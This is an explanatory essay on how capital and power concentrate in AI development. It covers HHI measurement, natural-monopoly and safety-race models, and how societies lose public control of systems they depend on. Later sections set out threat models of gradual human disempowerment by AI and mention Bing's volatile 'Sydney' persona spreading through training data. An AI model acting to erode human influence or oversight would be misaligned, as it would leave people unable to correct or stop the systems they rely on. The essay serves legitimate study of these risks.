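# Concentration of Capital and Power in AI Development, and Public Control over the Systems Societies Depend On

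## What concentrated power and public control mean

Concentration of power in AI development means that a few companies, investors or governments hold most of the money, equipment and decision-making authority behind the most capable AI systems. Public control means that citizens can, through institutions such as courts, regulators and parliaments, understand, contest, correct or stop a system that affects them. The two are linked because hospitals, banks, ministries, businesses and individuals increasingly depend on AI that they neither own nor fully understand. In this debate, a user depends on a system if its withdrawal or failure would do more harm than the user can readily bear.

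Much of the argument depends on three claims. The first is that concentrated money and commercial rivalry shape the kinds of AI that companies build. The second is that reliance on poorly understood systems weakens public understanding and control. The third is that concentrated economic power becomes political power. People who accept all three still disagree about what the main danger is. Some fear private companies most, some fear a state that takes over the same systems, and others think competition keeps both in check.

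### The layers of AI production

A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, comes near the end of a long supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls one organisation upstream of another when it provides inputs that make the other's AI work possible; the recipient is downstream. Counts of the layers in this chain differ. Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (a bank that serves central banks), list hardware, cloud, training data, models and applications in *Unpacking the AI supply chain*. When analysing power, it helps to treat data as an input to models and distribution as a separate layer, because the firm that writes an application often does not own the channel through which people find it.

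Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, identifies three bottlenecks in chip manufacturing: advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory into one working processor; high-bandwidth memory; and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Cloud companies put the chips into data centres and rent out compute, meaning the chips and data-centre capacity that developers use to train and run models. The largest, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Electricity supply increasingly constrains cloud companies. Akimitsu reports that a typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for a grid connection.

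Developers of frontier models need an amount of capital that few can raise, because they must pay for compute before they earn any revenue. They also need data that rivals lack, now that public datasets are running short, as Gambacorta and Shreeti note. Makers of applications, the programs that use a model for a particular purpose, can start far more cheaply, but they struggle to find customers who will pay and change how they work. In distribution, the scarce resource is access to users, such as a default position in the operating system, search page or office software they already use.

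*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) divides this chain into two parts. The upper layers, from chips to data centres, need large amounts of capital and run short of supply. In the lower layers, models and applications, the main worries are competition and slow adoption. A newcomer with a good idea can therefore enter the applications market much more easily than chipmaking. Some developers also publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. These models free users from the developer's terms, though users still need chips to run them.

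BIS's *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (2026) reports that many of the largest AI firms, especially those from the United States and China, are active in several layers of the supply chain at once. Economists call this vertical integration when one company owns or controls successive stages of production, such as chips, cloud and models. It can lower costs and give customers a service whose parts work together, but it can also mean that a developer rents its computers from a company that sells a competing model.

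Cen and colleagues describe the AI supply chain as a network with loops, in which company A invests in B, B in C, and C in A. No company in a loop is clearly upstream of the others, and some loops may inflate the market value of everyone involved. These connections also spread responsibility across companies. If a bank's chatbot misleads a customer, the fault may lie with the bank, the firm that built the application, the developer of the model or the supplier of its data.

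### Market power and the measurement of concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few actors hold most of a resource, a market or decision-making authority. Market power is a firm's ability to set prices or terms without losing its customers to rivals. Concentration often leads to market power, but only concentration is easy to measure.

The usual yardstick is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. To compute it, take each firm's share of the market in per cent, square it, and add up the squares:

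HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Suppose four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market. The squares of these shares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, so the index is 3,000. The index reaches its maximum of 10,000 when one firm holds the whole market, and is close to zero when there are very many tiny firms. Squaring makes large firms count for more than their share, so the leader in this example holds 40 per cent of sales but contributes more than half of the index. Akimitsu, drawing on an older literature, divides 10,000 by the index to find the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value. In this example, that number is about 3.3.

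American authorities use the index to screen mergers. Under *Guideline 1* of the Department of Justice's 2023 merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Five equal firms would give an index of 2,000, which is above that threshold, and six would give 1,667. A merger that leaves a market above 1,800 and adds more than 100 points is presumed unlawful, though the companies may rebut the presumption with evidence. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, their combined 30 per cent share would contribute 900 points instead of 500, raising the index by 400 to 3,400.

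The line at 1,800 is a disputed convention. The authorities drew it in 1982, raised it to 2,500 in 2010, and went back to 1,800 in 2023. After the administration changed, the new Federal Trade Commission chairman, Ferguson, told his staff in February 2025 that the 2023 guidelines would stay in force until the agencies revised them. *The Merger Guidelines Memoranda* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, attacked that decision, arguing that worries about rising concentration were misplaced to begin with.

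Akimitsu reviews several reasons, beyond the choice of threshold, why economists are cautious about concentration indexes. A firm may have won its share by being better or cheaper, in which case a high index reflects successful competition. The index also depends on how the analyst defines the market. When a national chain enters most towns as a new competitor, concentration can rise nationally while falling in those towns. The index can also differ depending on whether one counts firms or countries. A layer of AI production may have many competing firms, and so a low index by firm, while nearly all of them are in two countries. The count by firm is more relevant to someone worried about prices, and the count by country to someone worried about a government cutting off supply.

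An index for one layer also doesn't measure how that layer depends on others. Four chatbots with a quarter of the market each produce an index of 2,500 whether they run on four clouds or on one. Marciniak (2026) notes in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* that several competing models may all depend on the same cloud provider, chip supplier or distribution platform.

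Finally, a supplier can have power over buyers even when the price of its product matters little to them. Akimitsu reasons that if an input makes up 1 per cent of a product's cost, doubling the input's price raises that cost by only about 1 per cent. Gallium, a metal that some chips require in small amounts, is such an input. But a manufacturer that cannot get the metal cannot make the product, whatever it offers to pay. The supplier of a cheap and irreplaceable input has little to gain from charging more, but a great deal of leverage from the threat to stop selling. The same reasoning would apply to an AI service that costs a hospital little but that the hospital cannot do without.

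### Political power

Political power is the ability to decide or change rules that bind others. It often accompanies market power, but the two are distinct. The only ferry company serving an island can charge what it likes within the law and still have no say over safety rules, taxes or the terms of its licence. In *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (Social Europe, 2026), Piergiuseppe Fortunato, an economist at the United Nations' trade and development body, argues that the same was generally true of dominant firms in earlier industrial eras, which had great economic influence while the authority to write competition, labour and financial rules stayed largely in public hands. He cites no cases to support this generalisation, and historians of railways or oil might well object to it.

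Political power can also exist without market power. A ministry that grants export licences may decide who can buy a product without selling anything itself. Private groups can have this kind of power too. Ten thousand small farms may together win a subsidy from parliament, even though none of them can move the price of wheat. So a low HHI does not prove that an industry lacks political influence.

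The economist Luigi Zingales argues, in Akimitsu's summary, that market power gives a firm both the profits to acquire political power and a motive to do so, since it wants to protect those profits. Favourable rules then protect the firm's market position, which reinforces the cycle. This can take the form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates.

Marciniak uses the term "private governance" for a case that falls between the two definitions. A provider's terms of service may determine what research its customers can do, how long it keeps their data, and whose account it suspends. Legally these are contract clauses, but they work much like public rules when the service is important and hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and effective review is unavailable. Unlike public rules, nobody voted on them. Whether to call this political power is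 partly a matter of taste, but a useful test is whether the people affected can negotiate or go elsewhere. If they can't, the provider is in effect making rules rather than setting terms.

### Four abilities that make up public control

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) say that many writers who warn of losing control never define it. They propose that being in control means being able to "set plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them. Achieving goals requires a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do, and intervening. They add that one should always ask who is in control and at what level. This matters for *public* control because a government may fully command an AI system while its citizens can neither question nor change what the system does to them, in which case they gain nothing from state ownership.

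For people who live with a system that someone else built, control comes down to four abilities:

- to understand the system, at least well enough to explain its decisions and to foresee where it will fail;
- to contest a decision before somebody who has the power to reverse it;
- to correct the system or stop it, which requires both access to it and some way of managing while it is off;
- to leave it for another, which requires that another exists and that the cost of moving is bearable.

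Marciniak gives a similar list, with explanation, negotiation, change of provider and redress. These abilities support one another. A person who does not know why a benefits office refused her claim will struggle to contest the refusal, and a customer who can credibly threaten to leave is usually taken more seriously when he complains.

All four can fade while formal authority stays the same. Suppose a head teacher buys software that assigns classes, rooms and teachers. School rules still give her the final say on the timetable, and for some years a deputy who used to build it by hand checks and changes each draft. Then the deputy retires, and no younger colleague has learned the work. This is deskilling, in which people lose a skill or never learn it because a machine does the job. The head approves the next draft after a glance, since earlier ones were fine. Psychologists call this automation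 bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

Then a parent asks why his daughter cannot take both physics and music, and the head has no answer. No rule has changed, and she still signs the timetable and may overrule the software. But moving one lesson upsets dozens of others, and nobody on the staff can fix them. Another supplier would take the school on, but someone would have to re-enter every record before term begins. This is called lock-in when the effort of switching keeps a user with a supplier it would otherwise leave.

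The head teacher lost control even though nobody took it. The supplier may be a small firm with many rivals and no interest in running schools. Chin and colleagues make the general point that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. The example also shows that dependence is distinct from concentration. Customers can be helpless even in a perfectly competitive market, while a monopolist could in principle publish its methods, hear appeals and make it easy to leave. Concentration makes matters worse mainly by removing the option to leave and by exposing many schools to the same failure.

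Marciniak finds that scientists can also have a right without the means to use it. Universities keep their academic freedom, but without industrial-scale compute, their researchers may be unable to reproduce or challenge what companies say about frontier models.

### The three claims as causal links

Each of the three claims says that one thing brings about another, so a correlation alone cannot settle it.

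The funding claim is that money and rivalry shape the AI that developers build. Gambacorta and Shreeti worry that when a few firms dominate, their private incentives have a disproportionate influence on what gets invented, and that those incentives may differ from the public interest. Evidence for the claim would include research topics, hiring or release dates that shifted after a new investor arrived or a rival launched a product, especially where documents from the time give that as the reason. The claim would be weaker if laboratories with very different backers, including public and charitable ones, built much the same systems in the same order, since that would suggest that the technology itself determines what gets built, regardless of who funds it.

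The dependence claim is that reliance on AI leads to the loss of the four abilities. Experimenters can test part of this directly by giving an AI tool to some people chosen at random and later comparing their unaided skill with that of the rest. Case reports of failures can show whether an institution could find the fault, stop the system and carry on without it. Finding that users keep their skills, or that institutions promptly replace bad suppliers, would be evidence against the claim. Neither method can test the broadest version of the claim, gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation in them.

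The wealth claim is that economic power leads to political power. The difficulty is that causation can also run the other way, since governments make people rich through contracts, licences and protection. It therefore matters whether the wealth came before the influence. Historical and statistical studies can look for policies that followed the wishes of the rich when most voters wanted something else. The claim would be weakened if very wealthy firms repeatedly failed to stop rules they fought hard against. Another version of the claim concerns the state's own income. A rentier state lives on revenue from a resource such as oil, rather than on taxes from its people's work, so it has less need of their consent. A government that drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies might come to resemble a rentier state, even if those companies never lobbied it.

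## Economic models of why AI development concentrates and how rivalry shapes it

The funding claim is that few companies can afford to build frontier models, and that rivalry among those few changes what they build. Economists have studied the costs of AI development with the tools they use for railways and power grids, and the rivalry with models of races. They have found that some of the conditions that make a race safer also leave one developer in charge.

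### Fixed costs and the pull towards few firms

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) analyses the market for foundation models, general-purpose models (including frontier models) that developers train once and adapt to many tasks. Training is a large fixed cost, which stays the same however many customers the developer serves. Adapting the model to a particular use, such as drafting contracts, costs much less, but that cost recurs for every new use. Running the model to answer a request (inference) costs little each time.

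Suppose that training costs $1 billion and that each unit of service costs $1 to supply. A developer that sells q units then has this average cost:

average cost = $1 billion / q + $1

At one billion units, the average cost is $2. If two firms each train a model and split the same customers, each spreads its $1 billion training cost over only 500 million units, so its average cost is $3. Together they spend $3 billion on a service that one firm could have supplied for $2 billion. Economists call such a market a natural monopoly.

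But two firms with identical models probably can't charge $3. If both start there, the one that cuts its price to $2.90 wins all the customers, and each extra customer costs it only $1 to serve. Its rival then has the same reason to cut to $2.80. The cuts stop only at $1, because below that a firm would lose money on every unit. At that price, neither firm recovers any of its training cost. Both may keep selling anyway, since closing down would not bring the money back.

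High training costs therefore produce a price war now but push the market towards few firms later. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to a price war in late 2024, and the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) also describes falling prices and some competition among language models.

Firms join such a war because they hope to outlast the others. If one of the two gives up, and the survivor raises its price to $3 and still sells a billion units a year, the survivor earns $2 billion a year above its running costs. A firm with an even chance of being the survivor would come out ahead on average if the high price lasted more than a year. Korinek and Vipra describe this pattern in the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where many firms entered and lost money for years before one or a few took the market.

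The survivor's high price may not attract a new competitor, because a newcomer would have to spend $1 billion on training, knowing that its arrival could push the price back to $1. Only someone with a great deal of patient capital would try. Korinek and Vipra give the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had a model in the top three of a widely used ranking within 17 months of its founding. They take this as evidence that newcomers can still enter if they can spend enough.

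The strength of the pull towards monopoly depends on whether training costs grow faster than the market. If demand in the example grows tenfold and training still costs $1 billion, the average cost is $1.10 for a single firm and $1.20 for each of two firms. Customers might pay the extra ten cents to have a choice of supplier. If training costs also grow tenfold, the average costs return to $2 and $3. According to Korinek and Vipra, spending on compute for the most advanced systems roughly tripled each year over the 15 years before they wrote. They say it is unclear whether these costs or expected profits will rise faster.

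The example also leaves out differences between models. If some customers prefer one developer's model, or dislike switching, that developer can charge more than $1 without losing all its customers. More firms can then survive than in the example.

Economies of scope, the savings from using one asset for several products, also favour large developers. The same model can edit prose, check code and plan a holiday. A developer that has already trained one can enter the legal market for the cost of adapting it, while a firm interested only in legal work must train its own model or rent one from a company that may become its competitor.

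### Scarce inputs, data and market tipping

A newcomer with money still needs compute, data and skilled people, and each is hard to get without the others. Korinek and Vipra point out that researchers prefer to work where compute is plentiful and colleagues are strong, so a new laboratory must pay more to hire them away. Good engineers in turn help the established laboratory get more out of each chip.

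A market tips when a modest lead grows until one firm has nearly all the customers. Social networks tip easily because each user wants to be where the others are. Korinek and Vipra think this network effect is weak for foundation models, since a chatbot user gains little when a stranger signs up. They take user inertia more seriously. They also discuss data feedback loops, in which customers' use of a model produces data that improve it, but doubt that these data are the main source of quality.

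AI development has one force toward concentration that platforms lacked. A laboratory whose models are better at programming and research can use them to build the next model faster. If progress doesn't become harder too quickly, the leader's advantage compounds. This could happen even in a market with many sellers and low prices, because the lead would come from work inside the laboratory rather than from winning customers.

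*Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2024) emphasizes data more. Gans distinguishes training data, which developers use to build a model, from input data, which the model needs each time it makes a prediction. For a shop's sales forecast, the training data might be ten years of receipts, and the input data might be this morning's stock and weather. Training data mainly affect who can enter the market, while input data affect how hard existing firms compete. An incumbent could sell its training data and still use them, but Gans argues that fear of creative destruction, in which a newcomer uses the data to displace the seller, discourages such sales. In his analysis, market power is less likely to last if firms can trade data with one another, because a firm that has fallen behind can buy what it lacks.

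Two formal models suggest that data can narrow or widen the gap between competing firms, depending on how firms get it. In *Equilibrium Characterization for Data Acquisition Games* (2019), firms compete for customers and can buy data to improve their products, and the gap between them narrows on average in every equilibrium. In *Competing Bandits* (2020), firms learn only from the customers they attract. A firm that starts slightly worse loses customers, and with them the data it needed to improve, so a small gap can become decisive.

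It is still uncertain which case describes AI better. ICLE, a law and economics centre sceptical of claims that data keep newcomers out, says that there are few economic studies of these feedback effects and little empirical support for them. Training data are now traded, and *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) reports deals reaching hundreds of millions of dollars. At such prices, a rich developer that has fallen behind can catch up with a rich leader, but a start-up probably can't. Data markets might therefore keep several large developers level with each other but do little for smaller ones.

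Vertical integration is the other route to concentration that Korinek and Vipra examine. A cloud company that owns a model could charge competing developers more for compute, or refuse to supply them. In 2024 they worried about Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, because it was also building models. But integration also has benefits. Two separate companies each add a profit margin to the final price, while a combined company may add only one. A combined company can also build specialised equipment without fearing that a separate partner will demand better terms once the money is spent.

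Concentration among AI suppliers affects the industries that buy from them. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models an economy that imports AI from a supplier with market power. Per-use fees raise buyers' cost of producing each unit. Access fees keep some firms out of the buyers' industries, which reduces variety. If a government caps only one kind of fee, the supplier collects more through the other.

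### A race between two teams

Price competition by itself is good for customers, but developers may also compete by taking fewer safety precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, in which teams race to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". In a commercial race, e can stand for the share of the prize that a team loses when a rival wins safely.

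Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by dropping its own safety just below s − D. It compares two payoffs:

- letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI is safe times the value of a rival's success;
- overtaking is worth almost s − D, the chance that its own AI is safe times 1.

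The follower does not try to overtake as long as s − D is no greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. So the leader can choose a safety level of D/e, or 1 if D is larger than e, without giving the follower a reason to overtake. A lower safety level would only add risk, because the leader is already winning.

If the lead D is 0.2 and e is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 0.6. The follower gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it lets the leader win and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 if it overtakes, so it gains nothing by reducing its safety further. If the lead halves to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 0.8. If the lead stays at 0.2 but e falls to 0.2, the leader can choose complete safety.

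More teams usually increase the risk, because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between zero and some maximum. If that maximum is 0.9 and e is 1, the average lead is 0.3 with two teams and 0.15 with five, so the average risk rises from 70 to 85 per cent. Surprisingly, the risk with two teams falls to 55 per cent if neither knows any capabilities, including its own. Extra teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team seldom wins against a large field.

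Under the formula, when e is 0.5, a lead of 0.5 makes the leader perfectly safe but also leaves it with no rival close enough to restrain it. The model gives a safe win the same value whether the winner shares the gains or rules everybody else, so it can't show whether the public should prefer one secure leader or several close rivals. The economists Korinek and Vipra face the same conflict. They warn that control of a market for human-level AI would bring unprecedented power, but they accept that society might have to give up some competition if AI became dangerous enough.

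Lowering e eases the conflict somewhat, because teams that share in a rival's success have less reason to take risks to prevent it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it through shared technology, common aims, joint projects and mergers, though mergers themselves concentrate power. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on their model to study another approach, in which developers promise in advance to share very large profits.

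### How later models change the result

A developer's incentive to be careful depends heavily on whom a disaster would hurt. *To regulate or not* (2019) models careful developers, who pay for precautions, and careless ones, who move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their own gains. In this model, a large enough risk gives even a selfish developer a reason to be careful.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that a disaster hits every competitor equally, whoever caused it. If a company's expected loss is $10 billion whether it or its rival deploys first, only the prize affects its decision. Making the disaster ten times worse would not change that decision. This reasoning fails if waiting makes disaster less likely. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, for instance, a follower has to accept lower safety than the leader to overtake it, so it can't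 ignore the risk.

Other models let developers adjust their speed over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose a speed at every moment, from a pause to full speed. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm's capability passes a safety threshold, which rises as safety research progresses. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Under some conditions, racing forever is the only equilibrium. Firms are more likely to slow down when safety research advances faster, when the hazard is higher and when they care more about future profits. According to Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh studied this kind of two-firm game and found that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Secrecy reduced the danger in the 2013 model, where teams chose their level of safety only once, but it is more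 of a problem when each firm's restraint depends on what it can see the other doing.

Gan's own model is an attempt to measure why laboratories hurry. It covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits how much compute they all put into making models more capable, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is about 4 per cent.

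The laboratories hurry partly because each considers only the share of the added danger that it would bear itself, and partly because the first to arrive wins a commercial prize. Gan attributes 65 per cent of the difference in risk to the contest for that prize. The figure falls to 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is assumed to be 25 per cent instead of 75 per cent.

As Gan says, these figures are illustrations, not estimates. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that the simulated laboratories used half their compute for research, because their other motives explained too little of that use. Any real motive missing from the model, such as a belief that the danger is small, could therefore be counted as competition for the prize.

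In Gan's model, if one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, so much of the danger remains. Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026, not to slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if they all immediately published their findings about capabilities, because none could then get ahead. In the 2013 model, by contrast, two equally capable teams take no precautions at all, because even the smallest cut in safety would win the race. Close rivalry is therefore dangerous only when cutting corners gives a team an advantage. Publication would in practice be less complete than Gan assumes, since laboratories keep some work private. Korinek and Vipra add that openly releasing a sufficiently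 capable model may itself be unsafe.

### Whether markets choose the right kind of AI

The race models treat AI as a single technology that developers build faster or slower. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, argues that markets can also steer innovation in the wrong direction. A hospital software company might develop a program that replaces clerks or one that helps nurses recognise rare illnesses. It will choose the more profitable program, which may not be the more useful to society.

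Taxes are one reason the two can differ. Suppose a clerk costs an employer $50,000 a year, including $10,000 in payroll tax, and an untaxed machine does the same work for $45,000. The employer saves $5,000 by buying the machine. But if the clerk's wage reflects the value of the work she could do elsewhere, society has replaced $40,000 of labour with $45,000 of machinery and is $5,000 worse off. Acemoglu is also concerned about harms to people outside the transaction, and about how past research steers future research. Once many engineers have worked on automation, the next advance in it costs less than a first advance in another direction.

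More competition would not necessarily solve this, because ten rival software companies would all face the same tax rules. But concentration can make the problem harder to notice if a few companies with similar business models pay for most of the research and nobody funds the alternatives. Korinek and Vipra report that Acemoglu also expects generative AI to add only 0.07 per cent a year to growth over a decade. They remark that concentration in AI would hardly matter if he were right.

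In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) make a related argument about the journalism, research and other information that AI depends on. Competition pushes a product's price towards the cost of producing one more unit, and another copy of an article costs almost nothing. A small publisher is therefore in the same position as the two AI developers whose price fell to $1, but is unlikely to be the one that survives. The gains go instead to large companies that can exploit information themselves. Vincent and colleagues want information producers to bargain together, which would deliberately reduce competition among them.

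Those who trust markets more can reply that developers have to please their buyers. A bank won't knowingly pay for a model that leaks its customers' records, and a hospital that wants a tool to help its nurses can pay someone to build one. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the 2013 model, similarly suggests that teams need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. The objection exposes a gap in the race models, since Gan leaves customer revenue out of the prize and Armstrong and colleagues treat precautions only as a handicap.

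Pressure from buyers, however, works best against failures that buyers can see and that harm them. An employer may welcome a program that makes its clerks unemployable, and a company that buys a chatbot would suffer almost none of the harm if the developer's next model caused a catastrophe. Buyers also need to be able to leave, which lock-in may prevent. Demand is therefore likely to make AI products more reliable for buyers, but much less likely to protect other people.

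### Assumptions that need data

An economic model can show that one outcome follows from another under stated conditions, and which condition matters most, but not whether that condition holds. To test the natural-monopoly argument, researchers would most need to know what each generation of AI models costs to train and how much developers earn from it before it is obsolete. For tipping, they would need to know how much an AI model improves with more customers, and how much a laboratory's own AI speeds up its research.

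The quantities in the race model are harder to observe. Tests of rival models give a rough idea of D, but nobody publishes e. One might infer e from whether a laboratory shortens its safety testing when a rival's release is near, and whether it shortens testing less when it owns a stake in that rival. The assumption that precautions slow development also needs checking. If much safety work improves the product, as assumed in the argument about buyers, a developer could take more care without falling behind.

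Economy-wide statistics provide only limited evidence so far. The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) finds that sales are more concentrated where AI innovation is more concentrated. This is a correlation, and it may arise because large firms are the ones that can afford to innovate. The same study finds no significant rise in market power among firms that adopted non-generative AI.

Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* argues that, several years in, the AI boom has not yet produced durable market power or demonstrable harm to competition. This is a fair objection to predictions of an immediate monopoly, but a much weaker one to Korinek and Vipra, who expect fierce competition first and concentration only once losses become unsustainable. Falling prices are consistent with both views. A better test would be whether prices rise after some developers drop out,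 and whether new ones then enter.

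## Arguments that people could lose control of systems they depend on

Competition restrains a supplier only while its customers can leave. Economic models usually treat leaving as a question of price, but political theorists have long argued that a society can adapt to a system until stopping it is no longer practical, even if nobody planned that result. Recent writers have extended this argument to AI that could replace people throughout the economy and the state. Others fear that a small group could deliberately use AI to take power.

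### How a society comes to depend on a system

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, surveys the older arguments in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He draws on Jean-Jacques Rousseau's idea that people can lose their freedom without anyone restraining them. In Rousseau's account, once some people smelted iron, others had to grow food for them, and both groups came to depend on an economy that neither could easily leave. Winner applies this idea to modern transport, food and energy systems. A commuter may have no way to get to work without a car, even though nobody forces her to own one. Winner adds that because such systems seldom restrain anyone openly, people seldom discuss dependence on them as a problem of freedom.

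Winner doesn't number the steps of the argument, but they run roughly as follows:

1. People delegate a task to a system because it does the task better or more cheaply.
2. They lose the skill themselves, and the alternatives disappear because nobody uses them.
3. Other people arrange their own affairs around the system, so the cost of withdrawing from it rises.
4. The people in charge keep their formal authority over the system but can no longer afford to stop it.

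The school with the timetable software went through much the same steps, but physical changes can make it even harder to stop using software. Suppose a county buys software that assigns ambulances to emergency calls, then sells two of its seven ambulance stations because the software lets five cover the same area. The council could still vote to drop the software, but ambulances would be slower to arrive until the county reopened the stations.

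The psychologist Bruno Bettelheim, whom Winner quotes, explained why people rarely stop this process early. He ran an institution for psychotic children and tried to examine how each new device affected its work. The advantages were always obvious, but the staff often noticed the drawbacks only after long use. By then they relied on the device, and its drawbacks seemed too small to justify giving it up. But the small drawbacks of all the devices added up to a significant change for the worse, so a series of sensible decisions can lead to a result that nobody would have accepted all at once.

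Technologies also depend on other technologies, which makes it harder to stop using any one of them. Cars, for example, need roads, fuel and traffic control. Winner calls this a "chain of reciprocal dependency", according to The Society Pages, a social science website. People may also adjust their ends to fit the means available, which Mars Hill Audio, an audio magazine about culture, describes as Winner's idea of "reverse adaptation". The ambulance service might start to judge itself by average response time because the software reports it, and pay less attention to patients in remote villages.

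The economist Thorstein Veblen saw the fourth step in factories, where a workman supervised his machine but had to run it to standards set by the process. Winner therefore asks "What governs?" as well as "Who governs?", in a passage quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*, to find out whether the requirements of a technical system constrain whoever holds office.

In "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (Daedalus, 1980), Winner argues that choosing a technology can also settle who has power. One of his examples is a mechanical tomato harvester developed by University of California researchers. The machine was so expensive that it suited only large farms, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. This could happen without anyone plotting against small farmers. Winner also argues that some technologies practically require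 a certain kind of authority, as the atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command. He thinks people have the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology, before equipment, investment and habit fix the choice in place.

The third step in the dependence argument is the weakest, because withdrawing doesn't have to keep getting harder. Governments removed lead from petrol even though engines and refineries had adapted to it. This took decades, but it was possible because refiners had other ways to make suitable fuel. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights, replacements for the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control at one level while keeping it at a higher one.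 The county may be unable to stop its software but still able to decide which calls take priority.

Chin and colleagues report an earlier writer's more radical objection, that people can't lose control because they never had it. No individual has ever controlled a national food supply, but the people who run it need customers and workers. This gives ordinary people some influence over it, which AI could weaken.

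### Gradual disempowerment

Railway passengers depend on the railway, but the railway also depends on fares and on drivers who can strike. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could make the second kind of dependence disappear. They are not describing a sudden revolt by machines. They make six claims:

1. The economy, culture and the state currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
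2. People influence these systems explicitly, through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. If AI supplies the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so harm in one can make the others worse.
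6. If all of them drift away from what people want, people may lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently, and may even struggle to survive.

Implicit control is easy to overlook because no society has yet lived without it. Citizens don't vote on whether soldiers will fire on a crowd, but a government that gives the order has to consider whether the soldiers will obey. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. A government that needs skilled workers also has a reason to build schools, even if it doesn't care about the pupils. People do much of the producing and most of the buying in the American economy, where pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent of output and consumer spending about 70 per cent.

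The two kinds of control are connected. A strike, for example, is a deliberate act, but it works only if the employer needs the strikers. This makes the third claim important, because people could keep every legal right they have now and still find those rights less useful.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies and states to replace people with AI. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a state may fear falling behind its rivals. The shift to AI could start before AI can do the work. A student who expects AI to do most translation in five years has little reason to study translation, and an employer who expects the same has little reason to train her. The resulting shortage of translators would make AI more necessary, even if it improved more slowly than they expected.

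Culture also depends on people. An ideology that ruined its followers used to decline as their communities failed, but AI systems could keep spreading it. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example of a cultural pattern that AI helps to sustain. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile personality called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, and the posts became training data. Models from other companies could then behave similarly after a few lines of prompting, though this did little harm.

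Harm can spread between the economy, culture and the state because influence in one helps to gain influence in another. A company that replaces its workers with AI may use its profits to lobby for looser rules and to advertise the benefits of automation. If it succeeds, it can replace more workers and earn more. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to influence policy and public attitudes.

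Attempts to repair one system can also weaken another. If workers lose their wages, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on their taxes. If the state regulates what AI may publish, it gains power over what citizens read. Giving voters more direct power over the state would make the state more vulnerable to AI's influence on public opinion.

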